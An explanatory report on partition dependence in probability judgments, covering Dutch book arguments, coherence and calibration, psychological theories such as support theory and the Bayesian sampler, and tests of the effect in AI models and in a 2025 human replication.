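# Partition dependence in the probability judgments of AI models and of the people who oversee them

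## What does it mean for a probability to depend on how outcomes are divided?

Partition dependence is a change in an event's judged probability caused only by how the possibilities are divided into categories. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1970s, and in 2026 researchers tested for it in AI models in a series of experiments.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) gave the standard illustration in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose someone wants to know how likely it is that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. They can ask, "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" Or they can ask, "Which day next week will be hottest?" and look at the probability given to Sunday. Ties aside, the event is the same. But the first question suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), while the second suggests seven. A person who has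 no forecast and spreads belief evenly over the possibilities that come to mind will give Sunday a probability of 1/2 when asked the first question and 1/7 when asked the second. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's answers lean towards these two values.

A case question is worded to suggest that an event either happens or does not. A class question presents the event as one of n competing outcomes. The ignorance prior is the probability of 1/n that each of n categories gets when there is no information to distinguish them.

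Wording can influence which partition a reader uses, but it does not determine it. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, reran several of the original studies, and at one point in their introduction they pair the wordings with the opposite partitions. They suggest that "hotter than all other days" might make a reader compare Sunday with each of the other six days, which leads to 1/7. That reading is possible, because the judgment depends on the partition the reader has in mind, which an experimenter cannot observe from the wording alone.

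### Events, partitions and the rules that connect them

An event is anything that will turn out either true or false, such as "Sunday is the hottest day". A partition divides all the possibilities into categories, exactly one of which will turn out true. The seven days make a partition (again leaving out ties), and so do "Sunday" and "some other day". Refining a partition means splitting one or more of its categories, and coarsening it means merging some, as when Monday to Saturday become "some other day".

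The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) built the tests in *Dutch Books for Language Models* from a partition of this kind. They divided the range of a stock's next daily return into four bins, with edges at minus one, zero and plus one standard deviation. Four bins can be combined into 2⁴ = 16 events, or 14 without the impossible event and the certain one: each bin alone, each pair and each set of three. A judge's probabilities for the four bins determine, by addition, the probabilities of all 14 events.

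That last step rests on the rules of probability. No probability is negative, and something certain has probability 1. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), which is called additivity. Because exactly one of A and not-A must happen, these rules imply that P(A) + P(not A) = 1, which is called complementarity.

These rules require a judge's answers on different partitions to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 1/7 to each day, for example, must give 6/7 to "some other day" than Sunday. A set of answers that meets all such requirements is coherent. The rules don't specify how many categories to use, or whether 1/7 is a better answer for Sunday than 1/2. Partition dependence makes answers incoherent, but this is easy to miss because answers of 1/2 and 1/2 to the case question sum to one, as do answers of 1/7 for each of the seven days. The conflict appears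 only when the two sets of answers are compared.

Judgments are subadditive when the probability assigned to a whole event is less than the sum of the probabilities assigned separately to its parts, and superadditive when it is greater. Unpacking an event means naming its parts in the description, such as writing "cancer, heart attack or another natural cause" instead of "natural causes".

### What incoherent numbers cost

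A classical way to show that incoherent probabilities are flawed is to treat them as prices. Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 to three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If the judge means these numbers, then 0.45 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the first outcome occurs, and likewise for the others. So the judge buys all three tickets for a total of 1.20. Only one ticket pays, so the judge collects 1.00 and loses 0.20 whichever outcome occurs. The seller can arrange this without knowing anything about the subject.

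If the prices had summed to 0.80, the opponent would have bought the tickets from the judge, and the judge would have collected 0.80 and owed 1.00. Partition dependence lets an opponent profit in the same way from a single event. The opponent buys a Sunday ticket from the judge at the class price of 1/7, sells the judge an identical one at the case price of 1/2, and keeps about 0.36.

Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* presents two theorems showing that prices that violate the rules of probability always permit a Dutch book, and that prices that obey them never do, as long as the number of bets is finite.

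Andrews and Sarkar applied the idea to language models' probabilities. In one case, which they picked because it was unusually bad, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between minus one and zero standard deviations, 0.3833 to a return between zero and one, and 0.8167 to a return between minus one and one. The model's answers were superadditive because the parts sum to 0.7833, less than the probability it gave the whole. A trader who bought both parts and sold the whole would make a certain profit of 0.0334. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake across the three bets at one unit, which reduces the profit to about 0.011. Their measure of incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit of this kind from a given set of answers, and it is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

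The threat of losing actual money is not very serious. The judge loses money only if the bets take place, and can refuse to bet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a generous bookmaker could also reverse every bet and give the incoherent judge a sure gain. The example is more useful for showing that the judge has put two different prices on the same thing, so at least one of them is wrong.

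The sum of the answers also gives a minimum for their total error. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bag of 20 tokens: 12 red, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow. Suppose a system, asked about each colour separately, gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 1.30. The true probabilities sum to 1, so the four answers must be off by at least 0.30 in total, or 0.075 each on average. We can work this out without knowing how many tokens of each colour are in the bag. But answers that sum to 1 can still be badly wrong, as they would be if the system gave 0.25 for every colour.

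### Coherence and calibration

Most evaluations of probability judgments measure calibration rather than coherence. A judge is calibrated if events happen in a fraction p of the cases to which the judge gives probability p. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Unlike coherence, calibration can be measured only when the outcomes are known.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still be incoherent. Suppose Sunday is the hottest day of the week in 30 of 200 weeks. The judge answers the class question with 0.15 every week, which is perfectly calibrated because 30 out of 200 is 15%. The same judge uses the forecast to answer the case question, giving 0.25 in 100 of the weeks and 0.05 in the other 100. Sunday is hottest in 25 of the weeks given 0.25 and 5 of the weeks given 0.05, so these answers are perfectly calibrated too. But every week the judge gives the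 same event two probabilities that differ by 0.10, and a trader could gain that difference each time by betting with the judge at both.

The class answers in this case form a constant predictor, a term used in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026). A model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Matta and colleagues add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the judge, so a calibrated judge may no longer be calibrated if, say, only the hard questions are kept.

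Coherent probabilities can still be wrong or uninformative. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent on any set of events, but would be ruined by betting on that forecast. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that chooses among three possible labels and always assigns 1/3 to "is it this label?" and 2/3 to "is it one of the other two?" Its answers satisfy every identity the paper tests but convey nothing about the particular case. Coherence is still the right tool for detecting partition dependence, because a calibration score on one form of a question cannot show whether the system would answer another form inconsistently.

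### When a changed answer is not an error

Some changes of answer are perfectly sensible, and an experiment has to rule them out before it can claim a bias.

The categories may carry information. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between descriptions. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, like "85% survive" and "15% die". They are information equivalent if a listener would learn the same things relevant to the judgment from either one. Logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information because people have reasons for choosing one description over another, and listeners can infer those reasons. Most of the paper's examples concern choices and ratings, but the argument also applies to probabilities. If a hospital checklist has a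 separate line for a rare infection, a doctor can reasonably infer that somebody thought the infection worth listing, and judge it slightly more probable.

The hottest-day question is a good test partly because this excuse is weak there, since everyone knows that a week has seven days. The excuse is stronger when the judge does not know the field and the list comes from someone who might. Experimenters assign the lists at random, so the list a participant sees carries no real information, although the participant may not know about the random assignment.

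The question's meaning may also have changed, since what a vague category covers depends on the categories listed with it. For example, "engine trouble" includes a flat battery until "battery trouble" is listed separately. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, considered this ambiguity as an alternative explanation for their results and concluded that it could not fully account for them.

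The change of meaning can be starker in software. A list of options is a partition only if exactly one option is correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) examines lists in which several are, such as passages that each answer a search query. A model asked about each passage separately could properly give two of them a probability of 0.9. If it is asked to choose from the list, it must divide a total probability of 1 among the passages. Three commercial systems asked to choose gave one passage more than 0.90 and another less than 0.10. The two sets of probabilities differ because the first question is whether a passage is relevant and the second is which passage is the answer. TypeSafe AI, which developed one of these systems, warns its users that the probability from a yes/no question is absolute, while the probability from a choice question is relative to the options listed. Li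 and colleagues avoided the problem by stating in every question that exactly one of three labels applies. The probabilities ought to agree then, and a disagreement counts against the system.

### Who is judging, and how the number comes out

The human evidence comes from both experts and people with no special knowledge. Fox and Clemen studied leading decision and risk analysts, who routinely list exclusive and exhaustive events and ask a specialist for the probability of each. Other participants were students and survey respondents, such as the 603 Americans whom Ding and Feldman recruited online.

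Annotators are people whom researchers or companies employ to label text, including the outputs of AI models. They usually pick a category rather than state a probability, so the relevant number is the share who pick each category. In ChaosNLI, a dataset that several of the 2026 experiments use, 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On an item about screening for substance abuse, 3 chose "follows", 37 chose "neither" and 60 chose "contradicts".

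The artificial judges include language models, which produce text, and the newer typed-decision models. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines the newer kind by their interface. A program supplies a document and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of options, and gets back a probability for every option but no text. TypeSafe AI released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026, and OpenAI's Decisions API and several open models followed. *Beveridge* (2026), which presents one of the open families, lists the usual question types as yes/no, a choice among options (up to 300 in its models), and a score on an ordered scale. The yes/no type corresponds closely to a case question and the choice type to a class question, so a programmer chooses the partition with every call, quite possibly without thinking about it.

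People who oversee AI rely on these probabilities because nobody can read everything a model takes in or puts out. They set thresholds on the probabilities to decide which comments to delete, which commands to run, and which doubtful cases to pass to a stronger model or a person. If a probability changes with the list of options, the decision can change too, and Zhou and colleagues stress that a single well-formed answer would not reveal this dependence.

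A typed-decision model returns its probability directly. With an ordinary language model the researcher needs a readout, a method of getting a number out, and there are two common ones. The first-token readout uses the fact that a language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token as it goes. The researcher asks for a one-word answer, looks at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and divides so that they sum to one:

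P(yes) = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

To get a written probability, the researcher asks the model to state a number and treats that number as the model's probability. Written numbers tend to be coarse. Li and colleagues collected 960 of them from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and found only eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the answers.

A third method is to have the model answer the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. Matta and colleagues note that this assumes variation between samples reflects uncertainty about the world.

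The choice of readout can change the finding. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two "yes" probabilities should sum to 1. On the same questions, their sum fell short of 1 by 0.264 on average with the first-token readout and exceeded it by 0.054 with the written readout.

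## Which theories explain the effect in people, and what does each predict?

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations. Support theory attributes partition dependence to the evidence that a description brings to mind, and the ignorance-prior account attributes it to a habit of starting with equal probabilities for each listed option. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler use the way people count remembered or imagined cases to explain incoherent judgments more generally, but they cover only some of the effects of changing a partition.

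### Support theory

In standard probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, however anyone describes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is zero or more and stands for the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total:

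P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If s(A) = 2 and s(B) = 2, the judged probability of A is 0.50.

The theory also needs a rule for how support changes with the description. As Brenner and Koehler explain, it distinguishes implicit disjunctions, such as "natural causes", from explicit disjunctions, which are their unpacked versions. Suppose A is an implicit disjunction with two parts, A₁ and A₂. The 1994 rule is:

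s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the parts can add support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose each part of A in the example has a support of 1.5 when named. The unpacked description then has a support of 3, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60. If we instead unpack B in the same way, the probability of A falls to 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. Tversky and Koehler found both effects in their experiments.

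Rottenstreich and Tversky weakened this rule in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997). They replaced the equals sign with a second inequality:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The unpacked description can now have any support from 2 to 3, which gives it a probability from 0.50 to 0.60. The title gives two reasons the support might fall short of the full sum. A reader may mentally repack the named parts into the broad category, or may start from one part and add too little for the other.

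The revision matters most when there are three or more possibilities. Suppose a crime has three suspects, one of whom is guilty, and each has a support of 1. A person weighs the first suspect against "someone else", which has a support of only 1.5 because it doesn't name the other two. The judged probability is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40, and the probabilities for all three suspects, judged this way, sum to 1.20. If the question instead names both of the other suspects, their joint support under the 1994 rule is 2, so each probability drops to 1/3 and the sum is 1. Under the 1997 rule, their joint support can be anything from 1.5 to 2, so the sum can stay as high as 1.20 even when the question names every suspect.

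With two hypotheses, P(A, B) and P(B, A) sum to 1 under either version because they have the same denominator and their numerators add up to it.

### The ignorance prior

Support theory could accommodate answers of 1/2 and 1/7 to the two hottest-day questions. "Some other day" would need the same support as Sunday to give 1/2, and six times as much to give 1/7. But the theory doesn't predict those levels of support.

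In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich proposed that people start from the ignorance prior of 1/n and then adjust it for what they know. Fox and Clemen proposed the same for formal assessments by experts in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. The adjustment is usually too small, so the answer stays too close to 1/n. The simplest formula for this is a weighted average:

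p = λq + (1 − λ)/n

Here q is the probability that the judge's evidence alone would suggest, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on that evidence. Suppose q = 0.2 and λ = 0.7. With two categories the judge answers 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29, and with seven categories about 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. Each answer lies between q and the prior of 1/n, so it is above q with two categories, below q with seven, and would equal q with five. An event that covers k of the n categories has a prior of k/n, so on the list of seven days "some other day" gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 6/7, or about 0.82.

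Clemen and Ulu used a linear model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. The model implies that adding an event B to another event raises the judged probability by the same amount whatever the other event is, provided the two cannot both happen and some possibilities remain outside them. Suppose the evidence suggests 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and the judge answers a yes/no question about each event, giving 0.29 to A, 0.36 to B and 0.50 to "A or B". The answers for A and B sum to 0.65, which is more than the judge gives to "A or B". But the prior contributes the same 0.15 to every answer, so it cancels when we subtract the answer for A from the answer for "A or B". The difference is 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21, which is λ times the evidence for B. This constant increase is the idea behind the property that Clemen and Ulu call interior additivity,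 which they used to design a method for reducing partition dependence.

Fox and Rottenstreich's own formula is a modification of support theory. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, state it in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = (n_f / n_a)^(1 − λ) × (s*_f / s*_a)^λ

Here f stands for the hypothesis being judged and a for its alternative. The n terms are the number of categories in each, and the s* terms are the support from evidence alone. The judge only counts categories when λ is 0 and uses only evidence when λ is 1, where the formula reduces to support theory.

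For the judge in the example, the evidence gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With two categories the odds formula gives a probability of 0.27, and with seven it gives 0.18, almost the same as the weighted average. The two formulas give very different answers for events the judge considers nearly impossible. If q is 0.001 and there are two categories, the weighted average is still 0.15, but the odds formula gives less than 0.01. A fixed λ in the weighted average therefore looks implausible for judges who know a lot, because evidence could never bring their answers below (1 − λ)/n.

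Fox and Levav also proposed that, after learning something new, people may form an ignorance prior by dividing the possibilities into categories that seem interchangeable, deleting any that the new information excludes, and counting the rest. In their example, a department interviews three job candidates, Ames, Boyd and Clark, in arbitrary order, and decides that Ames is stronger than Clark. How likely is it that Ames is the strongest of the three? Someone who divides the possibilities by who is strongest will delete Clark and answer 1/2. Someone who divides them by complete ranking will start with six orders and delete the three that put Clark above Ames. Ames comes first in two of the three remaining orders, so the answer is 2/3.

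The correct answer is 2/3. Beating Clark is some evidence that Ames is a strong candidate, which makes it more likely that Ames would also beat Boyd. The partition by strongest candidate is too coarse to represent this evidence. So a judge who counts categories can get the right answer if the categories are still equally likely when the judge counts them.

The account's main weakness is that researchers cannot observe n. Fox and Levav suggest that people use two categories by default, because any event can be thought of as happening or not. An explicit list, the wording of the question, or the number of values that a feature can take may prompt them to use more. This is plausible, but a researcher who can choose both n and λ after seeing the answers can fit nearly any result. The account is testable only if the experimenter fixes the list in advance and assumes that changing the list does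 not change the weight on evidence.

### Noise in memory

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability, but with random errors. In their model, a person remembers m episodes, each with a flag that is 1 if the event happened in that episode and 0 if it didn't. To judge the event's probability, the person counts the 1s and divides by m, but misreads each flag with probability d, whether it is a 1 or a 0.

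If P is the true proportion of 1s, the person correctly reads a fraction 1 − d of them and mistakes a fraction d of the 0s for 1s. The expected estimate is therefore:

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, an event with a true proportion of 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.14, and one with a true proportion of 0.95 gets 0.86. Although the errors are random, they bias estimates for rare events upward, because a rare event has far more 0s than 1s to misread.

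Now suppose the person separately judges n events, exactly one of which must happen. The true proportions sum to 1 and each estimate adds d, so the expected estimates sum to:

(1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

On average, the probability estimates for two mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility sum to 1. The estimates for three such events sum to 1 + d, and those for the seven days of the week sum to 1.50 when d = 0.1. By the same algebra, when n mutually exclusive events make up a larger event, the sum of the estimates for the parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d.

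The noise formula is the same as the ignorance-prior formula with n fixed at 2. Setting λ = 1 − 2d turns λq + (1 − λ)/2 into (1 − 2d)q + d. Average answers from an experiment that only asks yes/no questions therefore can't separate the two accounts, even though the effect comes from misread memories in the noise account and from a starting point of 1/2 in the ignorance-prior account.

Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from combinations of judgments in which the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires P(A) + P(B) to equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). Suppose the four true values are 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.60. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 0.34, 0.42, 0.18 and 0.58. Each is wrong, but both sides sum to 0.76. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's individual judgments were biased but balanced in this way on average. It is hard to see why unrelated rules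 of thumb for "and" and "or" would produce errors that cancel.

The cancellation isn't perfect. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, note that the two sides differ in predictable ways for particular pairs of events. Costello and Watts later accounted for these differences by allowing more noise in judgments of "A and B" and "A or B" than in judgments of A alone or B alone, but this adds a second parameter to the model.

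Costello and Watts also criticise support theory for needing a separate assumption to explain why judgments of two complementary events sum to 1. This criticism seems only partly fair, because the sum follows directly from support theory's formula. But Tversky and Koehler chose a formula with that property, whereas in the noise model the sum follows from the assumption that misreadings are equally likely in both directions. An older memory model, Minerva-DM, fails to predict a sum of 1 because it counts remembered cases that resemble the event, including irrelevant ones, and so overestimates both the event and its complement.

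The noise model predicts that unpacking a single description has no effect on the expected estimate. "Natural causes" and "cancer, heart attack or another natural cause" refer to the same event, so they have the same flags. The model also predicts that the length of a list has no effect, as long as the judge considers each event separately.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues get the same averages without assuming that people misread anything. In their example, someone at a village fair wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stick with one throw. The person remembers or imagines a single throw, which knocks the coconut off. If they went by the proportion of successes, they should be certain of succeeding, which is absurd.

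A sensible person would allow for the smallness of the sample. In the Bayesian sampler, people start with a prior belief about what the probability might be, then update it with the cases they recall or imagine. The prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, which is symmetrical around 1/2, and the estimate is the mean of the updated distribution:

estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of cases and S is the number in which the event happens. The formula in effect adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. With β = 1, the person at the fair gives a probability of 2/3 to hitting the coconut, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should sum to the first, 2/3, but they sum to 1.

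Since S is NP on average, the expected estimate is:

(N / (N + 2β)) × P + β / (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β). For example, eight cases and β = 1 give d = 0.1. To see what a realistic prior might look like, Zhu and colleagues combined how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in a large collection of British English with the numbers that people assign to those phrases. The best-fitting β was 0.27, which would give a person who considers five cases a d of about 0.05.

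The two models therefore explain the same average bias differently. In the noise model it is a by-product of errors, while in the sampler it is a correction that makes estimates from small samples more accurate but also incoherent. Larger samples improve both accuracy and coherence. This matters even if the sampler's exact prior is wrong. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the model to show how more coherent judges could also be more accurate, as its data suggest.

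Calling the correction rational is a stretch, as Zhu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Someone who puts the same prior on "hit", "hit and knocked off" and "hit but not knocked off" has inconsistent beliefs before seeing any throws. A Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories, would avoid this by spreading the imaginary cases over the finest categories and giving a broader event the total for its parts. Judgments would then be coherent on average, which people's are not. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people use the cruder prior because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound. (Does success at the fair include the coconut staying in one piece?)

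The Dirichlet prior also shows how the sampler could produce partition dependence. If the judge adds β imaginary cases to each of n listed categories, the estimate becomes (S + β)/(N + nβ), which pulls answers towards 1/n. This is the ignorance-prior formula with λ = N/(N + nβ). The judge's estimates would be coherent on average if the judge used the same categories for every question, but not if the judge adopted whatever categories each question listed. In this version λ falls as the list gets longer. With eight cases and β = 1, it is 0.80 for two categories and 0.53 for seven.

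The noise model and the sampler differ in their predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy given that it is frosty. In the noise model, the person reads a flag for ice and a flag for frost, and can misread either. In the sampler, the person imagines frosty days and counts the icy ones, so the usual formula applies. Some combinations of judgments should therefore average zero under the noise model but not under the sampler when the events are strongly correlated. Zhu and colleagues tested eight of these combinations with 59 participants, and seven differed significantly from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler was the best fit for about 68% of individual participants, and the noise model for 31%. The result counts against only this version of the noise model, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a noisy counter who imagined only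 frosty days would produce the same averages as the sampler.

Extreme answers are another way to test the theories. A sampler with β = 1 and eight cases can't give an answer below 0.1 or above 0.9, but a person who misreads flags will sometimes answer 0 or 1. The predicted frequency of these answers depends on how many cases people consider, and in Zhu and colleagues' data the better-fitting model changed with the number they assumed. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes estimating that number from how much a person's answers vary when they are asked the same question again.

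### Likely and unlikely examples

In an unpacking experiment, participants either judge each part separately or make one judgment of a description that lists the parts. The noise model and the basic sampler explain why separate judgments sum to too much, but not why listing the parts in one description would change the answer.

Listing the parts of an event can raise or lower its judged probability. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, cite a finding that people consider death by homicide less probable than death by homicide "from an acquaintance or from a stranger". But when the description names an unlikely part and lumps the rest together, the judged probability goes down. This decrease is a problem for support theory. Both versions of the theory assume that s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂), so they predict that unpacking a hypothesis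 never makes people judge it less probable.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a more realistic sampler, in which the search for cases starts from the examples in the question and each case tends to resemble the one before. Someone who reads "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" starts with examples that easily bring more cases to mind, while someone who reads a list of rare specialities starts with examples that bring few to mind and may stop before thinking of the common ones. *The samplr package*, which presents software for modelling thought as sampling, lists this pattern as one that sampling algorithms can reproduce.

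Quantum-probability models use the mathematics of quantum theory but don't assume that the brain relies on quantum physics. In these models, a person's answer to one question can depend on which question they considered before it. Busemeyer and colleagues use the models to explain unpacking effects in both directions and the difference between case and class questions. However, Zhu and colleagues report that the noise model fit people's judgments better for several combinations of events.

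### Predictions and tests

The table shows what each theory predicts in its basic form. "Separate judgments" are judgments of n events, exactly one of which must happen. The last two columns concern a single judgment.

| Theory | Two complementary events | Three or more separate judgments | Naming the parts of the event | Listing more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support theory, 1994 | Sum to 1 | Sum to 1 or more; exactly 1 if each question names every rival | Raises the judgment or leaves it unchanged | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
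| Support theory, 1997 | Sum to 1 | Sum to 1 or more, even if each question names every rival | Same, but the rise may be smaller | Same, but the fall may be smaller |
| Ignorance prior (weighted average) | Sum to 1 if the judge uses one partition for both | Sum to 1 on a shared list; to 1 + (n − 2)(1 − λ)/2 as yes/no questions | Raises it if the judge counts the parts as separate categories | Lowers it, by an amount that depends on the number of categories |
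| Noise model | Sum to 1 | Sum to 1 + (n − 2)d | No change | No change |
| Bayesian sampler | Sum to 1 | Sum to 1 + (n − 2)β/(N + 2β) | No change, unless the examples steer the search | No change |

The easiest way to separate the ignorance prior from noise is to ask about an event whose probability lies between 1/n and 1/2. Suppose the judge's evidence supports a probability of 0.30, with λ = 0.7 and d = 0.15. Both formulas give 0.36 for a yes/no question. If the judge then sees seven categories, the ignorance-prior formula gives 0.25, which is below 0.30, while the noise formula still gives 0.36.

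Support theory also predicts that the judged probability falls when the question lists more rivals, so this experiment can't separate it from the ignorance prior. An experiment that varied how much evidence the rivals bring to mind could separate them. Splitting one dull rival into three equally dull ones should change the answer a lot if people count categories, and very little if they weigh evidence. Naming a single vivid rival that people had forgotten should do the opposite. Fox and Levav also argue that when people have no way to tell the possibilities apart, only counting explains why so many give exactly the fractions that a partition implies.

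The effect of extra evidence could distinguish support theory from the noise model. Tversky and Koehler found that separate judgments add up to even more when the evidence is compatible with the hypotheses, as when a detective learns something incriminating about every suspect. Support theory can explain this if the new facts strengthen the case against each suspect more than they strengthen the case for "someone else". In the noise model, the sum depends only on d and the number of suspects, so the new facts should change it only if they make memory noisier.

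None of the theories in the table easily explains one set of results. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* reports that people's probability judgments for two complementary events sum to less than 1 in some cases and more than 1 in others. The paper revises support theory's formula to allow for people treating the hypothesis they are judging differently from its alternative.

The ignorance prior could explain such sums if people switch partitions between the two questions. In the earlier example, a judge who thinks of seven days when asked about Sunday gives it a probability of 0.18. If the same judge thinks of only two possibilities when asked about "some other day", they give it 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.71, and the two answers sum to 0.89. If the partitions are swapped, the answers sum to 1.11. An experimenter could test whether people switch by asking them to explain their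 answers in writing, as Fox and Levav did for some of their puzzles, and checking which possibilities they mention.

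## How large is the effect in people, and when does it fail or reverse?

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated how likely a death in the United States was to have a particular cause. They gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, about a quarter more than the 58% that other participants gave to natural causes as a whole.

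Support theory attributes the extra 15 points to the evidence that comes to mind when a question names a cause. But the noise model fits just as well. It predicts that the sum of three parts will exceed the whole by 2d, so people would only need to misread about one remembered case in thirteen (d = 0.075). The ignorance prior also fits if people see two possibilities in each question and give the prior a weight of 0.15. To separate these explanations, researchers had to change the partition while keeping the event the same.

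### Rewording the question

Fox and Rottenstreich did this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* by changing only the wording. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) report the results for the hottest-day question in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research Volume III*. University of Chicago undergraduates gave a median probability of 0.30 that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 0.15, or about 1/7, that next week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday.

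This was one of three questions in Study 1a, which had 94 participants. The others asked whether the University of Illinois would win a women's lacrosse title and whether General Motors would rise more than any other stock in the 30-stock Dow Jones index. Across the three questions, 1/2 made up 19% of answers to the case wording and 8% of answers to the class wording. The difference was larger for 1/n, which made up 19% of answers to the case wording and 49% of answers to the class wording.

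Study 1b tested whether the class wording just makes any event sound less likely. It asked 42 people about an event that covers most of the categories, that the warmest day of next week will be a weekday. Someone who thinks "it will or it won't" still starts from 1/2, but someone who counts days starts from 5/7, or about 0.71, so the class wording should raise the answer. The mean was indeed higher with the class wording (0.72) than with the case wording (0.61), and 55% of the class group answered 5/7, compared with 23% of the case group. The medians hardly differed (0.71 and 0.69), so the gap in the means must come largely from some very low answers in the case group. Still, the reversal is hard for the noise model and the basic Bayesian sampler to explain, because neither contains anything that the wording could change.

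In Study 3, participants had some relevant knowledge. They learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and they read part of a letter describing one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability that K.T. would get an offer was 0.40 among the 32 people who saw the case wording and 0.23 among the 41 who saw the class wording. In the case group, 6% answered exactly 1/10, against 28% in the class group. This is weaker evidence of counting than it looks, because 1/10 is also the share of applicants who get an offer, and the class wording may have reminded people of that share, which they should have been using anyway.

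Study 4 replaced the probability judgment with a choice. Each of 144 people could take a guaranteed payment or gamble on a larger one, which they would receive if General Motors was the day's best performer in the index. More people gambled with the case wording (23%) than with the class wording (11%), but the difference is significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test.

### The 2025 replication

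In their replication, Ding and Feldman gave all 603 participants the questions from these four studies. They left out Study 2, in which students estimated their own scores relative to their group, because the original article gave so few details of its methods. The replication was a Registered Report, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. They replaced Illinois, which had left the lacrosse league, with Michigan, and General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM.

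The table shows median probabilities, with the case wording first. Effect sizes are differences between the two groups' means, measured in standard deviations. The original Study 1a has a single effect size for all three questions combined.

| Event | Ignorance priors in the replication | Original medians | Replication medians | Original effect | Replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day (1a) | 1/2 and 1/7 | 0.30 and 0.15 | 0.24 and 0.15 | 0.55 (all of 1a) | 0.25 |
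| A team wins the lacrosse title (1a) | 1/2 and 1/7 | – | 0.20 and 0.15 | 0.55 (all of 1a) | 0.15 |
| A stock rises most of 30 (1a) | 1/2 and 1/30 | – | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.55 (all of 1a) | 0.08 |
| The warmest day is a weekday (1b) | 1/2 and 5/7 | 0.69 and 0.71 | 0.60 and 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| K.T. gets a job offer (3) | 1/2 and 1/10 | 0.40 and 0.23 | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The two weather questions and the job question replicated clearly, including the reversal for weekdays. The weather effects were about half their original size, while the job effect was nearly as large as before. The lacrosse result was significant on a test that compares ranks but not on one that compares means. The stock result was not significant on either test.

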